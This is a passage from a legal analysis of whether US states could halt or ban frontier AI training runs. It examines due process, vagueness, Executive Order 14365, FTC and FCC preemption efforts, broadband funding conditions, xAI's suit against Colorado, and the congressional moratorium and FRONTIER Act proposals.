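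A state can act first and hold the hearing later if the danger is urgent. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors wanted to seize and destroy 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. The warehouse company demanded a hearing first, but the Supreme Court ruled against it because people might eat the poultry in the meantime, and the owner could sue afterwards if the inspectors were wrong.

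In 1981 the Court applied the same idea to stopping work, when it upheld a federal law that let inspectors immediately close a surface mine that put the public in imminent danger. The mine's owner could ask for temporary relief and was entitled to an answer within five days. A state could copy that procedure for training runs. A mistaken halt would be easier to correct than the destruction of food, because the company could resume from its checkpoint. An order to delete the checkpoint before a hearing would be far harder to defend.

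The state must still show that it can't wait. It clearly can't if agents are attacking hospitals. In the day-29 case, the model is on the company's own servers and the run has 29 days left, so officials have time for at least a short hearing. California courts normally require a party seeking an emergency order to notify its opponent by 10 a.m. on the previous court day, which a state could easily do.

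Mark and Scher consider due process a negligible obstacle to licensing AI, but they advise legislators to specify what right a developer has to train a model and when that right begins. A company that has only applied for approval usually has a much weaker claim to a hearing than one whose approval the state wants to revoke.

### How vague a danger standard can be

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if it leaves officials free to enforce it arbitrarily. Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law or laws that restrict speech. A compute threshold is about as precise as a law can be, while "unreasonable risk", the phrase in SB 1047 and in New York's original RAISE Act, is much vaguer.

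The developer would cite *Johnson v. United States* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing provision for crimes with "a serious potential risk" of physical injury. The provision made judges estimate the risk of an imagined typical version of the crime. But the Court added that it did not generally object to laws that apply a risk standard to what somebody actually did. A state can therefore defend an "unreasonable risk" standard more easily when it has test results from a specific model than when it tries to judge a training run that has not started.

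Bernal's ruling on AB 2013 suggests that complaints about technical terms won't easily persuade judges. xAI objected that the law did not define "dataset", and he noted that the company used the word without difficulty in its own complaint. In its separate suit against Colorado, xAI also argues that "reasonable care" is too vague, according to National Law Review (2026). As with SB 1047, the state can reply that courts routinely apply such standards.

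### The best defence against each action

The developer should rely on free speech against action A, the compute ban, because only that defence could persuade a court to strike the ban down. The state would still have the better argument under *O'Brien*. The threshold is too precise for a vagueness challenge, the legislature owes nobody a hearing, and a takings claim would probably bring only money.

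Vagueness is a developer's best argument against action B, though all of its arguments are weak. A duty to be able to stop costs little to meet and restricts almost no expression, but a developer could challenge a duty to stop whenever the risk becomes "unreasonable" by arguing that the term is vague. If the statute also requires the developer to publish its assessments of that risk, it could rely on *X Corp.* as well.

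Fair procedure is the strongest defence against action C, especially if the state wants an order before the developer has had time to answer the state's evidence. Florida's request also raises a speech problem because it would require outside approval for every new model, which resembles a licensing system. Mark and Scher explain that if training counts as speech, such a system generally needs clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and the government must justify each refusal. Florida's request, as reported, provides none of these safeguards.

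A developer's best defence against action D is a property claim, but only once it has a permit or a building. A company that has only applied for a permit can rarely claim that the state took anything from it. A company with a finished cluster and no electricity could demand compensation, and officials would have to give it a hearing before revoking a permit it already held.

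## Presidential and agency action against state AI laws

Developers can raise defences based on free speech, property and fair procedure. The federal government has been trying to establish its own argument, that federal policy overrides state AI laws. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 for this purpose on 11 December 2025, but a year later it had not displaced any frontier AI laws. Two older doctrines, on foreign affairs and on work done for the federal government, could be greater obstacles to a training halt.

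### What the order tells each agency to do

The White House's order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), commits the United States to "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It gives federal officials a list of tasks, most with deadlines, but does not declare any state law void. Three tasks were due on 11 March 2026. On 24 April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the agencies had neither completed nor announced any of them.

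| Task | Who | Due | Position when last reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge state AI laws in court | A Justice Department task force | Set up by 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January; the department joined a suit against Colorado in April |
| Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Department | 11 March | Not announced by 24 April |
| Deny leftover broadband money to states on the list | Commerce Department | 11 March | No notice by late June |
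| Consider a federal reporting standard for AI models | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the Commerce list | No list by 24 April, so no deadline yet |
| Explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws on model outputs | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 11 March | Proposed on 1 July; still a proposal on 29 November |
| Recommend a preemption statute | Two White House advisers | No date | Framework published on 20 March |

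The missing Commerce list held up other parts of the plan, because the broadband condition and the FCC's deadline both depend on it. The list must include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. The administration could try to put SB 53 and the RAISE Act in the second group. A ban on large training runs fits neither group, but Commerce could still list it as onerous because it conflicts with the goal of dominance. Listing a law has no legal effect until somebody sues the state or withholds money from it.

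The order also bars the two advisers from proposing that Congress preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on the state's own purchase and use of AI, or on "AI compute and data center infrastructure". The infrastructure exception does not cover "generally applicable permitting reforms", so the advisers could propose faster permits for all large building projects, including data centres. It otherwise covers most of action D, the refusal of a permit or electricity.

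A state might argue that action A, the ban on training above a compute threshold, is also a law about "AI compute", though the phrase more naturally refers to the buildings and machines than to the calculations done with them. The argument would help little in court anyway, because the exceptions restrict only the advisers, and under section 9 the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

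### The administration's reasons and the states' replies

The administration argues that American companies can win the race against foreign adversaries only if they are free from "cumbersome regulation". In the order, it says that fifty sets of state rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. It also says that some states push ideology into AI models, and cites Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" as an example. At the signing, Trump said that either the United States or China would win. He also complained about needing approvals from fifty states, where "one hostile actor" could stop a project, as Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) reported.

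The "hostile actor" argument fits a training halt, which could delay a model nationwide, better than it fits the laws states have passed.

State officials of both parties objected before Trump signed the order. In June 2025, 17 Republican governors signed a letter opposing a ban on state AI laws, and in November, 36 state attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders to oppose a later version (both cited in EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission*, 2026). California's attorney general has warned against relying on Congress alone, given its years of delay on data privacy (Hindustan Times, *Elon Musk's xAI sues US' Colorado over state's new AI law*).

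EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, disputes the claim that states are holding back the AI industry. It calculates that more than 80 per cent of state AI bills fail and that most cover narrow uses. It adds that California, which has among the most AI laws of any state, is still home to most of the country's AI companies. This is good evidence about disclosure laws but poor evidence about a training ban, which no state has tried.

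The order has not deterred most state legislatures. In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, Levy (2026) found that six months after Trump signed the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, though with narrower laws than they had first attempted.

### Why an order cannot displace state law

An executive order is an instruction from the President to the officials who work for him. It can bind other people only if the Constitution or a statute gives him that power. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and in *Youngstown* (1952) the Supreme Court held by 6 to 3 that he had no power to do so. Several justices gave weight to Congress having considered a similar seizure power in 1947 and decided against it. A state could make the same point about AI, since Congress has considered a moratorium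 on state AI laws and not passed one.

*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is a closer precedent, because a President tried to override state law directly. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death, although the police never told him of his treaty right to contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to review his case and about 50 others, and President Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that Texas could ignore the memorandum, because Congress had not made the international ruling enforceable as domestic law. An order that rests only on an economic policy is in a weaker position than Bush's memorandum, which at least sought to honour a treaty obligation.

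*Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) makes it very difficult for the administration to argue that a state law is preempted because it conflicts with federal priorities, even if no statute mentions AI. Kansas had prosecuted three immigrants for using other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms at work. The immigrants argued that such prosecutions interfered with the federal government's choices about whom to charge. The Court ruled against them 5 to 4, holding that upsetting federal enforcement priorities is not enough for preemption because only federal law can displace state law.

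Alan Butler, the head of EPIC, wrote days after the order was signed that the President has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He is right, but the order's drafters seem to have known it, since the text calls for a national standard made with Congress and tells agencies to act within existing law. The practical dispute is therefore about what agencies and courts can do. An agency can displace state law by issuing a valid rule under a statute. The federal government can also pay a state to drop a law, within limits, or persuade a court to strike it down.

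### The FTC's theory of deception

A federal agency's rule can preempt state law only on subjects over which Congress has given the agency authority. In 1986 the Supreme Court stopped the FCC from overriding state rules on how telephone companies depreciated their equipment, because Congress had left that subject to the states. Since 2024, judges have also had to decide for themselves how far an agency's statute extends, rather than defer to the agency.

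The FTC enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about AI. In its announcement, FTC (2026), the agency argues that customers expect an AI system to be accurate and objective, so a company that secretly steers the system's answers toward ideological goals may be deceiving them. The agency also argues that a state law that pushes a company to do this is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

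The proposal names Colorado's act as an example. According to PPC Land, it also cites a figure that over 90 per cent of users never check an AI system's answers, to show why hidden steering matters.

Even if the theory is right, a policy statement is a poor way to enforce it. The law firm BCLP (2026) says such statements are normally the least binding form of agency guidance. In 2009 the Supreme Court gave no weight to a similar claim by the Food and Drug Administration, which had written in the introduction to a drug-labeling rule that federal law preempted state lawsuits over missing warnings. An FTC rule would carry more weight, but the agency would need to follow a long procedure to issue one.

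The theory also has a gap, because a company could comply with both Colorado law and the FTC Act by telling its customers that it had followed Colorado law. Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), complying with state law does not excuse deceptive steering, but a company may avoid deceiving anyone by being truthful about its model's aims. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) explains that the disclosure would have to be repeated, clear and conspicuous. Because a company could comply with both laws, the FTC would have to rely on the obstacle argument, although states have enforced their own versions of the FTC Act for decades.

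EPIC told the FTC that obeying a consumer protection law is not deceptive, and that breaking one is more likely to deceive consumers. It accused the agency of threatening companies that "dare to comply with the law". That accusation slightly overstates the proposal, since the FTC objects to undisclosed steering and not to compliance itself, but a cautious company might still read the proposal as a warning.

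EFF (2026) objected that the FTC would judge which AI outputs are accurate enough, which EFF considers a prior restraint on speech. It also argued that the suggested disclaimers make the problem worse. This is awkward for the administration, because its own order treats some state disclosure laws as possible First Amendment violations.

Comments on the FTC's proposed policy statement closed on 31 July. As of early September, the agency had not said when it might adopt a final policy, according to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem*. The article also noted that the FTC has no test to distinguish an honest mistake from deliberate steering. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as proposed.

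A final version would hardly affect a training halt, because a company that stops a run on a state's order does not change its models' answers or deceive anyone.

### The FCC's proposed standard

The FCC's task bears more directly on frontier laws. A federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models could displace parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but the FCC's authority to adopt one is doubtful. The Communications Act gives the agency power over communication by wire and radio, which does not include training a model in a data centre. In 2019 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's attempt to ban all state net neutrality rules, because the agency had just disclaimed the power to impose such rules itself. The FCC has an even weaker claim to authority over companies whose products merely travel over the internet.

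EPIC and a group of state attorneys general had already opposed a version of this idea in December 2025, when they filed comments in an FCC proceeding on barriers to building wired networks. EPIC describes the proceeding as an attempt to preempt state AI policy.

A valid FCC standard would not affect a state's power to ban or halt training, because a duty to report does not conflict with a duty to stop. But it could deprive the state of some of the evidence it would need to justify a halt.

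### Broadband money as leverage

The Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD) is a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend internet access. By March 2026, Commerce had approved 50 of 56 state and territory plans, and roughly $21 billion was going to networks, according to S&P Global. About the same amount was left over. The order directs Commerce to deny these leftover "non-deployment" funds to states with onerous AI laws, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

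The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, announced on 6 March that it needed more time to review comments, as Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told senators in February that the states would get the money, and in April he promised guidance within two months. The guidance had not appeared by the end of June, according to Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD ‘Non Deployment Funds’* (2026).

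The leading case on such conditions is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), in which the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 per cent of highway funds from states that allowed drinking under 21. Such a condition must promote the general welfare, be clear to the states in advance, relate to the purpose of the money, and not require anything unconstitutional. The amount withheld must also not be so large that the state has no real choice.

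Coercion is probably the states' weakest argument against the BEAD condition. California's entire BEAD allocation was about $1.9 billion, less than 1 per cent of its annual state budget. The Medicaid money at stake in 2012 was a far larger share of state budgets.

The states have better arguments on clarity and purpose. Congress never mentioned AI laws when it created BEAD, and the states planned their networks before the condition existed. To connect AI laws to broadband, the order requires Commerce to explain how fragmented AI rules undermine broadband networks and the applications that run on them. That connection is weak for a law about training, because a data centre that trains a frontier model does not need faster internet in rural homes.

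Another difference from *Dole* is that the President, not Congress, set this condition. Commerce's best legal basis may be its power under the BEAD statute to approve other uses of the money that serve the programme's goals. But deciding how a state may spend a grant is different from deciding which laws it may have. In June 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island blocked the Transportation Department from requiring a group of states to help with immigration enforcement in order to receive grants, partly because Congress had not authorised the condition.

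The order also calls for every federal agency to consider attaching AI conditions to its discretionary grants. A state that already has a conflicting law could keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce that law while it receives the money. A state could thus give up a training ban to keep a grant, even if federal law did not preempt the ban, although its governor might need the legislature's consent to suspend a statute.

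### xAI v. Weiser

The Justice Department's best-known action against a state AI law began with a private company's lawsuit. On 9 April 2026, xAI asked the federal court in Colorado to block SB 24-205 before it took effect on 30 June. The 2024 law required developers and users of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Only the attorney general, Philip Weiser, could enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, sets out xAI's four claims:

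- Free speech: the law would force xAI to change the training, instructions and answers of its model, Grok, to fit Colorado's views, and to publish statements about bias.
- Interstate commerce: the law would regulate development outside Colorado, although xAI has its headquarters in California and no office in Colorado.
- Vagueness: terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" were too unclear.
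- Equal protection: the law exempted different treatment meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, but not other different treatment.

xAI did not claim that the executive order had displaced the law. It used federal policy as background, arguing that Colorado was putting its own politics ahead of "American AI dominance", in a passage quoted in KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026).

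Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case, and the court agreed. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains that the department's complaint relied on equal protection. The department alleged that the law both compelled and authorised companies to discriminate by race, sex and religion. A 1964 civil rights statute lets the Attorney General join private suits over such discrimination. The argument cannot be used against a training halt, because a halt treats nobody differently by race, sex or religion.

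Colorado replaced the law before any judge ruled on it. The state House passed the new bill, SB 26-189, by 57 to 6 on 9 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The replacement relies mainly on giving people notice of automated decisions. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature, but it was not the only pressure to change the act. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act in 2024. KUNC reports that other leading Colorado Democrats, including Weiser, had pressed the legislature to delay it. A working group that Polis convened published a proposed rewrite on 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued.

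Of the questions the court left open, the most important for frontier laws was whether a state restricts speech when it makes a company train a model differently, as xAI had argued. A ruling for xAI would have strengthened a developer's case against a training halt, and a ruling for Colorado would have badly weakened it. The court also never decided whether Colorado could regulate development in other states, whether the law's terms were too vague, or whether its diversity exemption was unconstitutional.

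### No federal suit against a frontier law

As of 1 December 2026, there was no public report that the task force had sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 or any other frontier law. New York's and Illinois's laws do not apply until January, but SB 53 has been in force all year. xAI's suit against Colorado also shows that a challenger can sue before a law takes effect.

The most likely explanation is that the task force lacks a strong claim. When the United States won most of its case against Arizona's immigration law in 2012, it could rely on detailed federal immigration statutes. No comparable statute covers AI training. The order also directs the task force to use "existing Federal regulations", but no federal regulation governs when a company may train a model.

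A First Amendment suit against SB 53's risk summaries would be more plausible, given the Ninth Circuit's rulings on compelled disclosure. But the speech rights belong to the companies, and the Justice Department may not be able to sue on their behalf. In 1980 a federal appeals court held that the department could not sue Philadelphia over police abuse of its residents without authorisation from Congress. The department would do better to join a developer's suit, but no developer is known to have brought one against SB 53.

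### Foreign affairs

A training halt would give the task force a bigger objection. Its lawyers could argue that a single state had interfered with the country's competition with China, and they would cite *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California had required insurers to disclose policies they or their affiliates sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs make claims. President Clinton had agreed with Germany on a 10-billion-mark fund to compensate victims, and his administration wanted insurance claims settled through an international commission. The Supreme Court struck down California's law 5 to 4 because it undercut the President's approach, even though the agreement did not expressly preempt state law.

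*Garamendi* shows that a President can sometimes displace state law without a statute, so it is the administration's best answer to *Medellín*. But in *Garamendi*, the President had made agreements with foreign governments on the same subject as the state law. "Global AI dominance" is a goal, not an agreement, and almost any state regulation of business could affect it. In *Medellín*, the Court also described the *Garamendi* line of cases as narrow, covering the settlement of claims against foreign governments or citizens.

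*Crosby* (2000), the case about Massachusetts's sanctions on Burma, currently helps the administration even less, because the ruling depended on sanctions that Congress itself had passed. Congress could create the same kind of conflict by passing a statute on AI training, but it has not done so.

The strength of the state's interest also matters. In *Garamendi*, the Court doubted that California had much interest in old European insurance policies beyond sympathy for Holocaust survivors. Preventing mass casualties at home is about as strong an interest as a state can have. In 2020, a federal judge rejected the first Trump administration's foreign-affairs challenge to California's carbon market, which the state had linked to Quebec's.

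A state could lose this advantage through careless drafting. If its statute lifted the ban on large training runs once China adopted a similar ban, the state would be conducting its own foreign policy. A neutral threshold of 10^26 operations avoids this problem.

An international agreement would change the preemption analysis more than anything the agencies have done so far. Suppose the President agreed with another government that companies in both countries could train models using up to 10^27 operations under joint inspection. A state limit of 10^26 would then forbid training that the agreement allowed. A court could find a conflict under *Garamendi*, though the state would argue that a President cannot override its safety laws by agreement without Congress or a treaty approved by the Senate.

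### Work done for the federal government

The other doctrine, intergovernmental immunity, already applies without a new statute or agreement. Under the Supremacy Clause, a state may not regulate the federal government directly, or discriminate against it or its contractors. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a state law that made it easier for workers cleaning up the Hanford nuclear site to claim compensation for illness. The law covered only people who worked at the site for the federal government, directly or through contractors, so it raised only federal costs.

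A training ban that singled out military models would probably fail for the same reason. A ban that applied to every developer would not discriminate, but a court could still strike it down if it stopped work that a federal agency had ordered. In 1956 the Court held that Arkansas could not require a contractor to get a state licence before building an Air Force base, because the state would be second-guessing the federal government's choice of contractor. Florida's demand for outside approval of every new OpenAI model would raise the same objection if the Pentagon had commissioned the model.

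*GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022) extends the argument to outright bans. California had banned private companies from running detention centres, and the federal immigration agency relied on them for nearly all its detention in the state. An eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the ban was probably invalid as applied to the centres the agency used, because it would give California a veto over how the agency did its work. If the Energy Department hired a developer to train a model for nuclear weapons research, California could not easily stop that run with action A or C. Action D would also be vulnerable if a state refused power to a data centre built for the project.

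The immunity would not protect a developer's other runs. Most frontier models are commercial products that the government also buys, and a halt to their training does not regulate the government merely because it is a customer. The Ninth Circuit set a similar limit in 2025, when it required the GEO Group to pay detained workers Washington State's minimum wage. A general law is allowed to raise a contractor's costs, so a state could probably require all developers, including contractors, to be able to shut down a run (action B). The difficult case is a company that signs a small federal contract for a model it was going to train anyway. A judge would ask whether the agency needed that run and controlled how the company carried it out.

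States can avoid much of this dispute by exempting training runs that a federal agency has commissioned, as SB 1047 partly did. But a model trained for the Pentagon may be just as dangerous as a commercial one, and the state would have to leave its safety to the federal government.

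## Bills in Congress to displace state AI laws

President Trump's order could not displace state AI laws by itself, but an act of Congress could. Members of Congress have tried to pass one since May 2025 but had not succeeded as of 1 December 2026. The first proposal would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. A bipartisan group of House members introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would displace state rules on only three subjects, and its wording seems to let a state ban large training runs outright.

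### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

House Republicans put the first moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Section 43201(c) would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models or systems "entered into interstate commerce". Hung (2026), writing about a Portland ordinance, warns that such a clause does more than displace conflicting rules and threatens to leave no space for any local voice. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for it, said two weeks later that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no had she known.

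Under the clause's three main exceptions, states could still enforce laws that made AI easier to deploy, general laws that treated AI like comparable systems, and any provision that carried a criminal penalty. The last exception would have let a state keep action A, the ban on training above a compute threshold, by making a violation a crime. A state with a purely civil ban could have argued that a half-trained model has not yet "entered into interstate commerce". That argument is weaker, because a judge would doubt that Congress meant to protect models on sale but let states stop them before they were finished.

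The Senate had to rewrite the clause to comply with its own budget rules. A budget bill needs only a simple majority there, but each provision must have a real effect on federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz therefore made the moratorium a condition of receiving federal broadband money, and later limited the condition to a new $500 million fund. A state could have kept its AI laws by turning down its share, a loss that would have mattered little to California. Opponents feared that the wording also put older and much larger broadband grants at risk.

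On 29 June, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on a five-year version. It exempted general laws on subjects such as child safety, deceptive practices and the use of a person's voice or likeness, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. An order to stop a training run would almost certainly have failed that test. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day, saying the compromise did not protect children well enough.

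She then forced a vote on removing the moratorium, which the Senate approved 99 to 1 on 1 July, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) recounts. Opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz voted for removal after his deal collapsed, and several senators who disliked this text would have accepted another version.

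In September, Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives, proposing another temporary moratorium on state laws that restrict AI models and systems in interstate commerce. In November, House leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. That attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December, days after the final defence bill appeared without preemption.

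### Whether Congress can simply tell states to stop

The 2025 moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing", according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). The lack of federal rules to replace them exposed the moratorium to an objection based on *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). New Jersey wanted to allow sports betting, but a 1992 federal statute forbade most states to authorise it. The Supreme Court struck down the statute because Congress could ban sports betting itself but could not order a state legislature to keep a ban in place. This rule against giving orders to state governments is called the anti-commandeering doctrine.

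A valid preemption clause, by contrast, must restrict private parties or give them rights. The moratorium imposed no duty on AI developers and did not expressly give them any right. It only barred states from enforcing certain laws, so opponents could argue that it was an order to state governments, like the betting statute.

Supporters could reply that the airline statute is worded the same way, and the Court still reads it as giving airlines a right. A moratorium would similarly give developers a right to train and sell models free of state AI rules. Congress has also barred states from taxing internet access since 1998 without imposing a federal tax instead.

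The supporters probably have the better argument. The opponents' best answer is that airlines still had to obey federal regulators, whereas no federal law deals specifically with AI training. But developers must obey general federal laws, including the FTC Act, and *Murphy* does not require Congress to regulate an activity before protecting it from the states. Congress could remove most of the doubt by adding one sentence that gives developers a right to train models without state restrictions.

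The objection did not apply to the Senate's version, because states could refuse the money. It is also much weaker against the 2026 bills, which would regulate developers directly.

### The White House framework and the June draft

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the legislative framework that Trump's order had called for. The White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, arguing that development is inherently interstate and affects foreign policy and national security. It also opposed creating a new federal AI regulator. States would keep their general laws, their zoning powers over data centres and control over their own use of AI. A statute that followed the framework would rule out actions A and B but leave most of action D, the refusal of permits or electricity, to the states.

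On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more detailed proposal, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Obernolte had long supported preemption, and Trahan joined him after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

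The draft defined development as what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including training it and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds. Action A would clearly have been unenforceable. So would action B, the duty to be able to shut down training, although a duty to be able to shut down a model already on sale might have survived under an exception for activities after deployment. A document from Trahan's office accompanied the draft and named some of the laws the draft would displace, including California's AB 2013, on training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The document listed the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as laws the draft would "federalize".

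Bullock expects courts to read "specifically regulating" more narrowly than "relating to", the phrase in the airline statute. But he thinks they would look at what a state law does and not just at how the legislature described it. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), which concerned a California ban on selling meat from animals that could not walk. Federal law prohibited states from adding to the rules for slaughterhouses, and the Court held that the sales ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. New York would face the same problem if it banned the sale of models trained without certain safeguards, because even if the statute mentioned only sales, a company could comply only by changing how it trained its models.

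The draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed auditors, and allowed fines of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could have asked courts to enforce some of these duties. For three years, states could not have passed a training ban, yet the draft gave no official, state or federal, a clear power to stop a dangerous training run. Bullock also found it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's safeguards inadequate.

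Technology trade groups such as the Business Software Alliance supported the draft, while labour unions and safety groups opposed it. The Democrats who chair a House commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but judged that it would do more harm than good without a narrower preemption clause. His main worry was that it would block stronger laws that states might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029.

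### What the FRONTIER Act would give Washington

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills and introduced the safety provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Democrats and three Republicans as sponsors.

The main addition is a federal power to halt training. Under section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process would have two stages:

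- A provisional order could take effect at once, without notice if the danger was too urgent, and would last up to 45 days.
- A final order would require written findings and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only by making new findings.

The company could request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. Violating an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. No state frontier law gives an official a comparable power.

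Section 8 would apply in the day-29 test, in which a half-trained model gives expert help with a biological weapon. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes such help if it is not publicly available, and a 45-day order would last longer than the 29 days left in the run. The government would also be more likely to find out in time, because the largest developers would have to give an independent assessor access to their records at any time. According to the July *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, an assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

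The bill would also make section 8 the only way for a federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would limit improvised actions like the Commerce Department's on 12 June, when it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. In practice, the company had to withdraw the model from the public.

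### Whether a training ban would survive section 9

Under section 9(b), no state could adopt or enforce a law, order or other requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three "covered subject areas". All three concern catastrophic risk:

- disclosure of a company's safety practices, test results or model characteristics
- audits and other assessments by outsiders, including any requirement to obtain approval before training or release
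- reporting of safety incidents to the government

A flat ban on training above 10^26 operations is none of these, because a company could comply without disclosing, reporting or submitting anything. The words "with respect to" also favor the state, because the Supreme Court held in a 2013 case about a towed car that the same words significantly limited a federal clause preempting state laws on motor carriers. Action A would probably survive under the literal text.

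Oddly, the state could ban every large training run but could not license the safe ones. If it allowed large runs after an outside expert had certified them as safe, it would be requiring approval as a condition of training, which section 9 expressly covers. A statute that lifted the ban for companies with good audits would be preempted for the same reason.

Action B would survive only in part. A state could probably still require a company to be able to stop a training run. But it could not enforce SB 1047's requirements to publish a safety protocol and hire auditors, which would let outsiders check whether the company had that ability and planned to use it.

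A developer would argue that Congress could not have meant to displace state paperwork requirements but leave a total ban in place. It would cite section 9(c), which preserves state rules on the use of AI only if they impose no obligations on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release". The state could answer that this proviso only limits an exception, and that an exception cannot forbid what section 9(b) allows. The sponsors' summary also helps the state, since it describes the clause as aimed at statutes like SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

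Even those three laws might not be preempted, because the word "new" is ambiguous. California could argue that SB 53 has bound developers since January 2026, so its duties are not new. The sponsors clearly thought otherwise, but courts give a sponsor's summary little weight when the text is unclear. Unlike the preemption clause in the June draft, this one has no expiry date. It also covers developers of any size, so a state could not demand a risk report on a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even though the federal duties would not apply to that model.

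A state that lost its reporting law could still get evidence, because its attorney general could opt in to receive companies' reports from the federal system. The bill's list of critical safety incidents includes any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt.

### Conflict with the federal halt power

Even if a training ban survived section 9, courts could still find that it conflicts with section 8. Much would depend on what the Secretary of Commerce had done. If the department had never examined a training run, a state order halting it would not contradict any federal decision. In 2002 the Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit under state law over a boat engine without a propeller guard, even though the Coast Guard had considered requiring guards and decided not to.

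The developer's case would be much stronger if the Secretary had suspended the run, found that the danger had passed and lifted the order. A state that then stopped the run for the same reason would be overruling him. The developer could compare itself to the carmaker in the airbag case, where federal regulators had deliberately left manufacturers a choice. It could add that the bill directs assessors to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, which a flat state ban would not allow.

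The state's best reply is that section 8 rules out action outside its procedure by "any department, agency, officer, or employee of the United States", and Congress could have added the states to that list. A judge might so find that the federal power was exclusive only within the federal government. But the state would find a permanent ban harder to defend than a 30-day halt while the Secretary decided what to do.

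### Whether the savings clauses protect nuisance suits

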